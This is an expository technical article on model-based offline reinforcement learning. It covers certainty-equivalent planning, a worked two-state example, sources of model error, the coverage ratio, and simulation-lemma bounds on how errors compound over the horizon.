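# Model-based reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset

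## Learning a policy from a fixed batch of data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner takes a sequence of actions in an environment, receives rewards that depend on them, and looks for a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time. The learner usually acts while it learns. In batch reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call offline reinforcement learning, it cannot, and must learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience that another person or machine produced. A model-based learner first estimates how the environment responds to actions, then looks for the way of acting that does best according to that estimate. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from optimising against an estimate that is never quite right.

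### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. In a chemical plant, the state might be a list of temperatures and pressures, the action a valve setting, and the reward the yield over the next minute. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the average reward. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities and the average reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

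A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, we need to summarize a stream of rewards as a single number. A common choice is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. In general, that sum is 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

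The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the discounted sum one can expect when starting in s and following the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same thing with the first action fixed at a, whatever the policy would have chosen. Q-values are the handier of the two, because they allow a comparison of actions within a state. The best attainable Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

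Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from whichever state comes next. Solving this equation also gives an optimal policy, which is to take the action with the largest Q in each state.

### The batch, and two ways to use it

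A batch is a list of records (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state, a is the action taken there, r is the reward received and s′ is the next state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) call such a record an experience tuple in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. It may be a mixture of several policies, and the learner may not know what it was.

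The reasons for learning from existing records vary by field. In medicine, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy and would not consider a half-trained one. But treatment histories already exist, with the physician's decisions as the actions. Robots can often practise, but practice is slow, and a household robot would need to practise each skill in many different homes. Old recordings can help. For example, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers has most of what it needs to make a soup with onions and carrots. In industry, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes engineers who want to replace an existing control system and are not allowed to train on the live one, but have logs of the old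 controller's behaviour.

A model-free learner estimates Q-values or a policy directly from the batch. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, uses each record to move Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). On a fixed batch, it passes through the same records repeatedly without adding any. *Batch Reinforcement Learning with a Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2020) distinguishes model-free learners of this kind as those that generate no synthetic samples. A model-based learner uses the same records to estimate P and R, and can then generate any amount of simulated experience, including for policies that have never been run. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider the main structural difference to be that a learned model is independent of any particular policy and can be used to evaluate others, whereas a learned value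 function is tied to a specific policy.

In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) object to the term "model-free". They note that it almost always means only that the algorithm has no model of the state transitions; assuming a Markov decision process is itself a model. They also give a reason to expect model-based learners to need less data than model-free ones. If the state is a list of d numbers, each record contains d pieces of information about the transitions, but Q-learning extracts only one number from it.

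Kaelbling and colleagues report an old experiment in a grid world of 3,277 states, in which Q-learning needed 531,000 steps of experience to reach an optimal policy. Dyna, which also learns a model and practises in it, needed 62,000 steps but about six times as much computation. Both algorithms gathered their own data, so this comparison of how much experience they need leaves open how well either would learn from data it didn't collect.

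### The two-step learner on four records

The simplest model-based learner works with tables. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set it out as follows. In the first step the learner chooses the transition probabilities that make the recorded transitions most likely, and the rewards that minimise the squared error against the recorded ones. When states and actions are few enough to list, this comes down to counting and averaging:

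P̂(s′ | s, a) = (records in which a in s led to s′) ÷ (records of a in s)

R̂(s, a) = average of r over the records of a in s

In the second step, the learner solves the Bellman equation with the estimates P̂ and R̂ in place of P and R.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The discount factor is 0.9 and the batch holds four records:

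| Record | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | stay | 1 | A |
| second | A | move | 0 | B |
| third | B | stay | 1 | B |
| fourth | B | move | 0 | A |

Each state-action pair occurs once in the dataset, so the learner assigns probability 1 to the transition it observed for that pair. It estimates that staying keeps it in the same state and gives a reward of 1, and that moving takes it to the other state and gives a reward of 0.

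The algorithm then plans by value iteration. It sets every Q-value to 0, then repeatedly computes new values by substituting the current ones into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. On the first sweep, all future values are 0, so Q(stay) = 1 and Q(move) = 0. On the second, the best action in either state is worth 1, so Q(stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and Q(move) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. These values hold for both states because the states are symmetric.

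| Sweep | Q(stay) | Q(move) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 8.95 |
| limit | 10 | 9 |

Each sweep multiplies the remaining error in Q(stay) by γ, so the values converge to 10 for staying and 9 for moving. Direct calculation gives the same values. Staying forever earns 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying earns nothing now and 10 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today. The learned policy of staying in both states is correct. Staying is worth 1 more than moving, a difference that Ma and colleagues later reverse by altering the recorded rewards.

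The example works only if the batch contains every state-action pair. Without the record (B, stay, 1, B), the formulas divide by zero, so the learner needs a default. Luo and colleagues give a cautious one that treats all next states as equally likely and assumes the lowest possible reward, which here is 0. Staying in A is still worth 10. In B, moving is worth 9, and staying, which is now untried, is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 9) = 8.55. The learner will therefore leave B for A, whereas with the missing record it would have stayed in B and received a reward of 1.

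### Treating the estimate as the truth

Planning as if the estimated model were the true environment is called certainty equivalence. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) still describes the method as counting the transitions, then solving the resulting decision process by value iteration or a related algorithm. The plan depends on the estimates but not on how many observations support them. In the four-record example, the learner has seen a move from A only once, yet it plans as though the outcome were certain. A hundred identical records would give it the same estimate and the same policy.

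The term "certainty equivalence" comes from economics, where it names a theorem shown by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. If the environment is linear, the loss is quadratic, and chance enters only as a disturbance added to the outcome, then the best decision under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every unknown took its expected value. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) traces the idea through monetary policy and notes that it fails when the *effect of the action* is uncertain. In that case, as William Brainard showed in 1967, the best response is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one.

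A small calculation shows why. Suppose an action of size u has the effect bu, where b has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the target is 1. Certainty equivalence sets u = 1, but the expected squared miss is (u − 1)² + σ²u², which is smallest at u = 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the best action is 0.8, because a larger action also magnifies the effect of the error in b. A learner with a fitted transition model faces the problem Brainard described, since it has had to estimate the effects of its actions. The theorem does not cover this case, so certainty equivalence is a working assumption for such a learner.

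Certainty-equivalent planning, which treats the estimated model as if it were correct, works well when data are plentiful. Hardt and Recht collect two results that support this. In problems small enough to tabulate, with equally many samples of every state-action pair, the reward lost by planning this way shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. No method can improve on how this loss depends on the numbers of states, actions and samples. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, an error of size ε in the estimates raises the cost by only order ε², because the cost is flat at the optimal controller.

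One of these results requires the batch to contain every action equally often in every state, which is rare when somebody else collected the data. The other, the ε² rule, holds only once the estimates are close enough to the truth. How close depends on the system, and Hardt and Recht construct one in which even an arbitrarily small error can make the controller unstable. The system has two registers. At each step, the content of the second moves to the first, and the controller writes a new number into the second. The aim is to keep the two equal, so the optimal controller writes back what the second register already holds. The controller that is optimal for this objective is therefore at the edge of stability. If the true effect of writing is α times what the model assumes, the second register is multiplied by α at every step, and for any α above 1, even 1.001, its content grows without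 limit.

### Three ways to plan in a model

Value iteration needs a table with an entry for every state and action. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no such table, so it needs a different planner.

One method uses an actor-critic, a pair of neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes a state and returns an action or a distribution over actions. The critic estimates the actor's Q-values. Both are trained on rollouts, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards simulated in the learned model. A rollout starts from some state, often one in the batch. At each step, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the reward and next state. The critic then adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the actor, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. The updated actor is then used to generate new rollouts. These methods descend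 from Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990 and which uses Q-learning instead of an actor and a critic.

Model predictive control plans at every step instead of storing a policy. From the current state, the planner simulates many action sequences in the model, say ten steps long, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. In the two-state example with a look-ahead of two steps, a planner in A compares stay-stay, worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, with stay-move at 1, move-stay at 0.9 and move-move at 0. It therefore stays for one step, then searches again from the state it observes.

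An actor-critic computes its policy in advance and then acts quickly, while model predictive control has to search at every step but can use a new reward function without retraining. Model predictive control also observes the state at each step, which gives it a chance to recover from errors. Hardt and Recht remark that feedback often compensates for errors in a model, which is why rough models are good enough for much of engineering. But the observations correct only the planner's estimate of its current state. The model learned from the batch doesn't change, so a planner that overrates an action in some state will overrate it again on the next visit.

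### What further data would correct

Online learning differs only on this point. Suppose a faulty sensor recorded the second of the four records as (A, move, 2, B), with a reward of 2 instead of the true 0. The learner now estimates that moving from A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and that staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9, so it moves. That policy is actually worth 9 from A, while staying is worth 10.

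Suppose an online learner begins with the same faulty estimate and starts each day in A. On the first day it moves, receives 0, and averages the two rewards to 1, making both actions worth 10. If it moves once more, the average falls to ⅔, moving is worth about 9.67, and from then on it stays. The learner did not have to suspect a mistake, because acting on the faulty estimate produced the data that corrected it. The offline learner has the same record and uses the same arithmetic, but it gets no new data, so it moves every time it is in A.

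This correction works only when the recorded reward is too high. If the sensor had recorded too low a reward for a good action, the online learner would have avoided the action and collected no evidence about it. This is why online methods explore, trying actions that look inferior, and why the convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Offline, neither kind of error is corrected. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the difficulty in terms of counterfactuals: the records don't show what would have followed from other actions, and the learner cannot try them to find out. Yet it has to consider them to do better than the behaviour policy.

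Mistakes can compound even when the data give the correct action for every state. Levine and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and co-workers about a learner that copies these actions and makes a mistake with probability ε on states like those in its data. Over a task of H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. One early mistake can take the learner to a state unlike any in its data, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may never recover. If the learner can also run its own policy and ask for the correct action in the states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 100 and 1, ignoring constants.

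Many existing algorithms are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from data that another policy produced. For some years this gave researchers reason to hope that they would also work on a fixed batch. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) found that standard off-policy algorithms, including the neural-network version of Q-learning, failed when the batch did not resemble the data that the current policy would produce. They traced the failure to extrapolation, meaning the values that a network assigns to actions missing from the batch. These algorithms normally correct such values by collecting more data as they learn, which they cannot do with a fixed batch.

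*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise between purely offline and online learning. A first policy is trained on the old controller's logs and runs for a while, producing new logs that are used to train a second policy. Each round of training is offline, but mistakes can be discovered between rounds. However, the environment can still change after the last round, and an optimal policy can become a poor one without anybody noticing. Kaelbling and colleagues raised this objection to any strict division between learning and acting.

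### Origins

Learning from a fixed batch grew out of several older lines of work. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) credits Simon with the first discussion of certainty equivalence for linear-quadratic problems. Kaelbling and colleagues apply the term to learned models, taking it from a 1986 book on control by Kumar and Varaiya. Batch methods themselves date from the 2000s, with the fitted Q-iteration of Ernst and of Riedmiller in 2005, which fits Q-values to the whole dataset by repeated regression. Levine and colleagues chose the name "offline" over "batch" in 2020 because "batch" could also mean a portion of data that an algorithm uses and then replaces. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats this explanation.

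Transition models have grown into large neural networks called world models. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term from an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber to his later work with David Ha. The early design paired a controller with a module that predicted the controller's future inputs, and the later work showed that an agent could train entirely inside a learned simulation. The Dreamer agents learn behaviour in this way, while DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the quantities its planner needs. Recent systems such as V-JEPA 2, Genie and Cosmos learn to simulate from very large recorded datasets.

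## Fitting the transition model and measuring its error

Fitting the transition model is ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action of each record as the input and the next state as the target. If a planner treats the model as correct, the model's errors carry over into its plans. Judging the model is harder than fitting it, because the same average prediction error can have almost no effect on a policy's performance or ruin it, depending on where the errors occur.

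### Choices of model

The probabilities estimated from the table of counts in the two-state example make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. Luo and colleagues note that these estimates are unbiased and converge to the true probabilities as the number of records grows. Each state's probabilities are estimated only from transitions out of that state. This requires no assumptions about how states resemble one another, but it also means that data from similar states can't improve the estimates. If the state consists of ten sensor readings with ten levels each, the table needs ten billion rows for every action.

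Control engineers usually begin with a linear model. They call the fitting of such models to recorded inputs and outputs system identification. The model is

s′ = As + Ba + noise

where s and a are lists of numbers and A and B are matrices. Least squares chooses the A and B that minimise the sum of ‖s′ − As − Ba‖² over the batch. With 12 numbers in the state and 4 in the action there are 12 × 16 = 192 coefficients. Each record supplies 12 equations, so 16 sufficiently varied records would settle them all if there were no noise. As Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out, least squares is also maximum likelihood here if the noise is Gaussian and its size known.

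Neural networks drop the assumption of linearity. The simplest kind outputs a single next state f(s, a) and minimises ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖², which leaves no room for chance. The usual remedy is a network that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the next state. Its loss for each of those numbers is

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

If the predicted mean is off by 0.1, this loss is 90.8 for σ = 0.01, −3.6 for σ = 0.1 and 0.01 for σ = 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the size of the error.

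Practitioners commonly train an ensemble of several such networks on the same batch, each with different random starting weights. Each network's output variance describes randomness in the environment. Disagreement between the networks suggests that the data are insufficient to determine the correct prediction. Luo and colleagues call this the mainstream design and report that it works well on simulated walking robots, where the current state contains everything relevant to the next one.

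Camera images have so many pixels that predicting them directly is difficult. A latent model first uses an encoder φ to turn the image into a short list of numbers, z = φ(s), and then predicts the next z from the current z and action. The Dreamer agents also train a decoder to reconstruct the image, so their loss still includes pixel error. Other designs drop the decoder and require only that the prediction match the encoding of the next image or give the right rewards. DreamerV2 replaced Gaussian latent variables with discrete ones and reached human-level performance on 55 Atari games. Luo and colleagues suggest that discrete variables may better represent several distinct outcomes.

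All these models predict one step at a time, so each prediction in a rollout becomes an input to the next. A multistep model takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the resulting states together. This avoids the feedback within the sequence, but the function to be learned is more complicated. Zidan and colleagues report that the Diffusion World Model, which works this way, improved on one-step models by 44% on D4RL, a widely used set of offline datasets and tasks.

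### Three sources of error

The most familiar source of model error is having too few samples. Suppose a state-action pair occurs four times in the batch and has two possible next states, each with a true probability of 0.5. One time in eight, all four records agree, and the estimated probabilities are 0 and 1. This error is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum over next states of |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|, which runs from 0 to 2. In this example the distance averages 0.375. The average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 6,400 records of this pair.

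Neural networks can need even more data. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, trained networks in an artificial environment whose dynamics and rewards were randomly generated networks. With N training samples, the squared error in the predicted reward fell as N to the power −0.96, and the error in the predicted next state only as N to the power −0.11. At those rates, ten times the data cuts the reward error by a factor of nine and the transition error by about 22%. Halving the transition error takes over 500 times the data. One would expect the transition error to fall more slowly, since the reward is one number and the next state is many, but the exponents depend on the dimensions and architecture used.

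More data does not help when the model class cannot represent the true transition distribution. Suppose a ball hits a post and rolls a metre to the left or a metre to the right with equal probability. A network that outputs a single next state minimises its squared error by predicting the average, which is the position of the post. A network with a Gaussian output does little better, because it predicts one wide distribution that is also centred on the post.

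A model with limited capacity can also use it on details that don't affect the value of any policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that left out the static would still value every policy correctly, but training for predictive accuracy rewards the model for fitting it, which may distort the part of the dynamics that matters.

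The third source of error is that the new policy will visit states and actions in different proportions from the behaviour policy, while an average over the batch weights them by how often the behaviour policy produced them. The problem is worst when the behaviour policy always took the same action in a given state. Suppose the true system is s′ = 0.9s + a and the behaviour policy always set a = −0.5s. Every record then satisfies s′ = 0.4s. The model s′ = 0.65s + 0.5a fits the batch exactly, and so does s′ = 0.4s, in which the action has no effect. Both would also fit held-out records from the same policy as well as the true model does. But under a policy that always sets a = 0, the state shrinks by 10% a step, while the two wrong models predict 35% and 60%.

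### The coverage ratio

To say how far the new policy's visits differ from the batch, let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over time steps t, and the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Let b(s, a) be the pair's share of the batch. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of d(s, a)/b(s, a) over all pairs. If the model's average error on the batch is ε, its average error over the policy's visits is at most Cε, because d(s, a) is at most C times b(s, a) for every pair.

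Suppose a driving model is exactly right on 99% of the records and has an L1 error of 1 on the other 1%, all from icy roads. Its average error on the batch is 0.01. For a policy that spends half its time on ice, C is at least 50 and the model's average error under the policy is 0.5. If the batch contained no icy roads, C would be infinite, and the average error on the batch would not bound the error under the policy.

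The guarantees that Dann and colleagues prove for learning from a data distribution contain this ratio, which they regard as the critical bottleneck. The ratio is harder to keep small with a planner, since the bound has to hold for every policy the planner might choose.

Covering state-action pairs is still a far weaker requirement than covering whole trajectories. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random and the new policy always takes one of them, C can be as low as 2, but the batch would contain a particular sequence of 30 actions only about once in a billion trajectories. Importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value by reweighting entire recorded trajectories, needs those trajectories to be covered, whereas Jiang stresses that a model trained by maximum likelihood needs only coverage of pairs.

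### The simulation lemma

The result that turns one-step errors into an error in value is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It concerns one fixed policy. Suppose for now that the rewards are known, and write V for the policy's value in the true environment and V̂ for its value in the model. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation:

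V = R + γPV

V̂ = R + γP̂V̂

Here PV stands for the average of V over the next state, when the policy picks the action. Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting γPV̂, gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂)

The term γ(P − P̂)V̂ is the damage that the model's error does at the present step, measured in value. The term γP(V − V̂) is the difference that we started with, one step later, in whatever state the real environment reaches. Substituting the equation into itself over and over replaces that term with the damage at each later step, discounted by its distance. If J and Ĵ are the values of the policy from the starting state, the result is

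J − Ĵ = γ/(1−γ) × average of (P − P̂)V̂ over d

This is exact. Each error is weighted by how often the policy visits the corresponding state and action in the real environment, which is why the coverage ratio matters. An error also matters only to the extent that it changes the expected V̂ of the next state. Assigning probability to the wrong next state does no harm if the model gives that state the same value as the right one.

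The familiar bound follows by assuming the worst about V̂. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V̂ lies between 0 and Vmax = 1/(1−γ). An L1 error of ε means that a share ε/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it can change the average of V̂ by at most εVmax/2. Hence

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γεVmax / (2(1−γ))

Jiang states a simpler version without the factor γ/2, εVmax/(1−γ). With an average L1 error of 0.01, this bound is 1 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, both the bound and the largest possible value are 100, so even the worst model satisfies it. In the earlier example, reaching an L1 error of 0.01 took 6,400 records of a single pair.

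If the rewards are also estimated, each with an error of at most ε′, the bound grows by at most ε′/(1−γ). *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that act on the whole history instead of the current state alone.

### How fast the error grows with the horizon

Jiang describes this error as growing linearly with the horizon, and Luo and colleagues describe it as growing quadratically, but both are describing the same expression. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound with one explicit factor of 1/(1−γ) and another inside Vmax. The bound therefore grows quadratically in units of reward and linearly as a share of the largest possible value. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon tenfold, and the bound rises from 1 to 100 in units of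 reward, or from 10% to 100% of the largest possible value. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the reward that follows H simulated steps is never more than 1, so the quadratic description does not apply. If each step misplaces a share ε of the probability, the error in value is at most Hε, and never more than 1.

Jiang says that linear growth in error, relative to the largest possible value, is the best one can hope for in general from one-step records. He adds that the planning guarantees of popular model-free methods are often quadratic on the same scale.

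In one of the bounds that Luo and colleagues collect, the model-error term grows only linearly with the horizon, even in units of reward. The bound applies to a model trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish recorded transitions from those generated by running the behaviour policy in the model. Their conclusion that this solves the compounding of errors seems too generous. The model error here compares the whole distribution of simulated experience with the recorded one, so it already includes some of the accumulation over time, and reducing it to a given level takes more data. The bound also keeps a term that is quadratic in the horizon for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At γ = 0.9, a divergence of only 0.01 makes that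 term 28, although no policy can be worth more than 10.

Part of the growth in the classical bound comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual argument lets the model misplace a further ε/2 of the probability at every step, without limit. With ε = 0.01, it has misplaced all of it after 200 steps and goes on counting. They track the overlap between the true and simulated distributions of states instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps at least 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, is still there. Summing over time gives the bound

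|J − Ĵ| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε′)/(1−γ(1−ε/2))

with ε′ again the error in the rewards. A two-state example attains it. In the true environment, a state pays 1 and leads back to itself forever. In the model, it pays 1 − ε′ and leaks with probability ε/2 to a state that pays nothing. The leak has the same effect as a smaller discount factor. No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, and the classical one is its straight-line approximation for small errors.

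| Bound for a transition error of 0.01 | γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, average error | 1 | 100 |
| The same with the factor γ/2, average error | 0.45 | 49.5 |
| Lobel and Parr, error in every state | 0.43 | 33.1 |

The tight bound requires the error to be at most 0.01 in every state, which a learner can rarely establish from a batch. An average error of 0.01 is a weaker condition, and it allows the value error to reach 49.5. Suppose the starting state always leads to a state with reward 1 at every step, but the model predicts a ½ chance of reaching a state whose reward is always 0 instead. The policy visits its starting state only once, so at γ = 0.99 that state has a weight of 0.01 in d, and an L1 error of 1 there contributes only 0.01 to the average. The model still undervalues the policy by 0.99 × ½ × 100 = 49.5, because the early error affects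 every later reward.

Planning selects the policy with the highest estimated value in the model. If the estimate for every policy is off by at most x, the selected policy is worth at most 2x less than the best one, because the estimate may be x too low for the best policy and x too high for the selected one. In the last row of the table, this bound is 66 out of 100.

A planner only has to compare policies, so it can do better than this if the model's errors are shared across them. A model that undervalues every policy by 30 still ranks them perfectly. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) subtract the identity above for one policy from the same identity for another, which gives the exact error in comparing the two. They then used a learned model to rank 45 policies in each of two simulated tasks. The correlation between the model's ranking and the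 real one was 0.96 in one task and 0.80 in the other, where 1 means the same order. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general claim. The policies were also trained in the tasks themselves rather than in the model, and Ariq and Ahmad expect comparisons to become less reliable after long optimisation inside a fixed model.

### Why squared error may not be the right error

Practitioners often report that errors compound badly in learned models, and much worse than in model-free methods, although in theory model-based learning should be as good or better. Jiang suggests that this discrepancy may arise because the one-step error practitioners minimise is different from the one the lemma requires, even though the accumulation over time is no worse than the lemma allows.

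Theoretical analyses usually assume that the model is trained by maximum likelihood, which minimises the sum of −log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the dataset. Given enough data and a model class that contains the true dynamics, this makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated next-state distributions small. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 error is at most the square root of twice this divergence, so guaranteeing an L1 error of at most 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.00005.

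In deep reinforcement learning, it is more common to train a network to predict a single next state by minimising its squared error. Suppose that a cart moves to 1.00 metres and the network predicts 1.01. The squared error is only 0.0001, but the L1 distance between the true and predicted distributions is 2, the maximum, because each puts all its probability on a different state. The L1 distance would also be 2 if the prediction were a kilometre out, so the lemma gives no useful bound in either case.

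A small distance is enough if values change smoothly. Suppose that the policy's values in the model differ by at most L times the distance between two states. The exact identity then gives

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γL/(1−γ) × average distance between predicted and true next states

With γ = 0.9, an average prediction error of 0.01 metres and L = 2 per metre, the bound is 0.18, while the maximum value is 10. If the cart is beside a drop, where the value falls by 10 within a centimetre, L becomes 1,000 and the bound 90. For random environments, a similar argument works with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

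Linear control fits both accounts because squared error is the likelihood loss there and values are quadratic in the state, so they are smooth over any limited range. Neither account holds for models of raw pixels. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie in which learned pixel models easily produced images that the real system could never show, and errors often built up rapidly afterward. A model with a small L1 error would produce images the system could show most of the time. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The smoothness condition also has a practical advantage, because it concerns values in the learned model, which the learner can examine, unlike the true environment.

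Timor and colleagues work out what smoothness buys when the model's reward function is learned as well. They assume deterministic dynamics and write L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the fastest rates at which the dynamics, the reward and the policy can change with their inputs. If ε and ε′ are now the largest errors in the predicted next state, as a distance, and in the predicted reward, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε′/(1−γ) + γL₂(1+L₃)ε / ((1−γ)(1 − γL₁(1+L₃)))

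The formula holds only if γL₁(1+L₃) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, that excludes any system in which a small difference between two states can grow by more than about 1% per step, such as a robot that is losing its balance.

The bound held in all 525 small synthetic and linear control problems tested. It was nearly exact in a few but about 65 times too large in the median case, so it is a poor predictor of the actual error. It can still guide design, because encodings that make the dynamics, reward and policy smoother lower the bound. According to the paper, this gain disappears if the smoother encoding also makes the next state harder to predict.

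### Losses that leave out the next state

Latent models without a decoder avoid pixel errors, but their losses can fail in other ways. One such loss trains the model to predict the encoding of the next state. Because the encoder produces both the input and the target, it can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict. In a stochastic environment, a high loss may mean either that the predictions are poor or that they are as good as possible and the encoding has kept something random. Jiang expects this loss to work when the encoded dynamics are deterministic and training can bring the loss close to zero.

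The reward-prediction loss, which MuZero made popular, gives every model the same target. It starts the model in a recorded state, replays the recorded actions and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. Jiang constructs a two-step example in which this loss prefers a wrong model to the true one, even with unlimited data. The actions are left and right. The first action makes no difference: it leads to state A or state C with probability ½ each, and pays nothing. The second action pays as follows:

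| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The wrong model has the same rewards but always moves to B, which the real environment never reaches. The behaviour policy chose its actions at random.

The true model's simulated state is A or C at random, whatever the recorded state was. Replaying the recorded second action from that state gives a predicted reward that is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so the expected squared error is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, while the recorded reward is 0 or 1, so its squared error is always ¼. The loss therefore selects the wrong model. The policy that goes left in A and right in C actually earns 1, but in the wrong model it earns ½. The loss fails because the recorded action is replayed even when the simulated state differs from the one in which the behaviour policy took it. Poor data don't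 explain the failure, since the coverage ratio for this policy is only 2.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace the fault to the variance of the model's predictions, which is included in the expected loss for a family of such losses. Training therefore favours models with too little randomness. They correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting the variance from the loss. In the example above, the true model's predictions have a variance of ¼, and subtracting it gives both models a loss of ¼.

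A tie still doesn't help a planner, so the rest of their remedy breaks it. They learn each state's value by an ordinary method and fit the model to predict those values. Under the best policy, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth ½. The true model then predicts the next state's value perfectly, while the wrong one has a squared error of ¼. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can give correct one-step values in a random environment, which supports the common practice of using deterministic models. In their experiments, models with randomness still did better in some environments.

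A different problem arises in deterministic environments. In another of Jiang's examples, the true environment has one state at each of H steps, and only the last action matters: left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. The wrong model's state records every past action, and its rewards are the same except that going right at every step gives 100. If the recorded actions are random, a trajectory contradicts this model with probability (½)ᴴ, which is about one in a billion for H = 30. The model assigns a value of 100 to always going right, whose true value is 0. The coverage ratio is again at most 2. Maximum likelihood would expose the wrong model after a few records, because the model predicts next states that never occur. Jiang presents these examples as worst cases, and he cites a 2023 result by Yi Tian and co-workers suggesting that reward prediction may be justified in linear systems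 with Gaussian noise.

### Fitting the model to the policies that will use it

The exact identity suggests fitting the model in states that future policies will visit and where their values are sensitive to model error. Dann and colleagues formulate this as a game between two players. One chooses a policy that maximizes the gap between its true and simulated values, and the other chooses the model that minimizes this largest gap.

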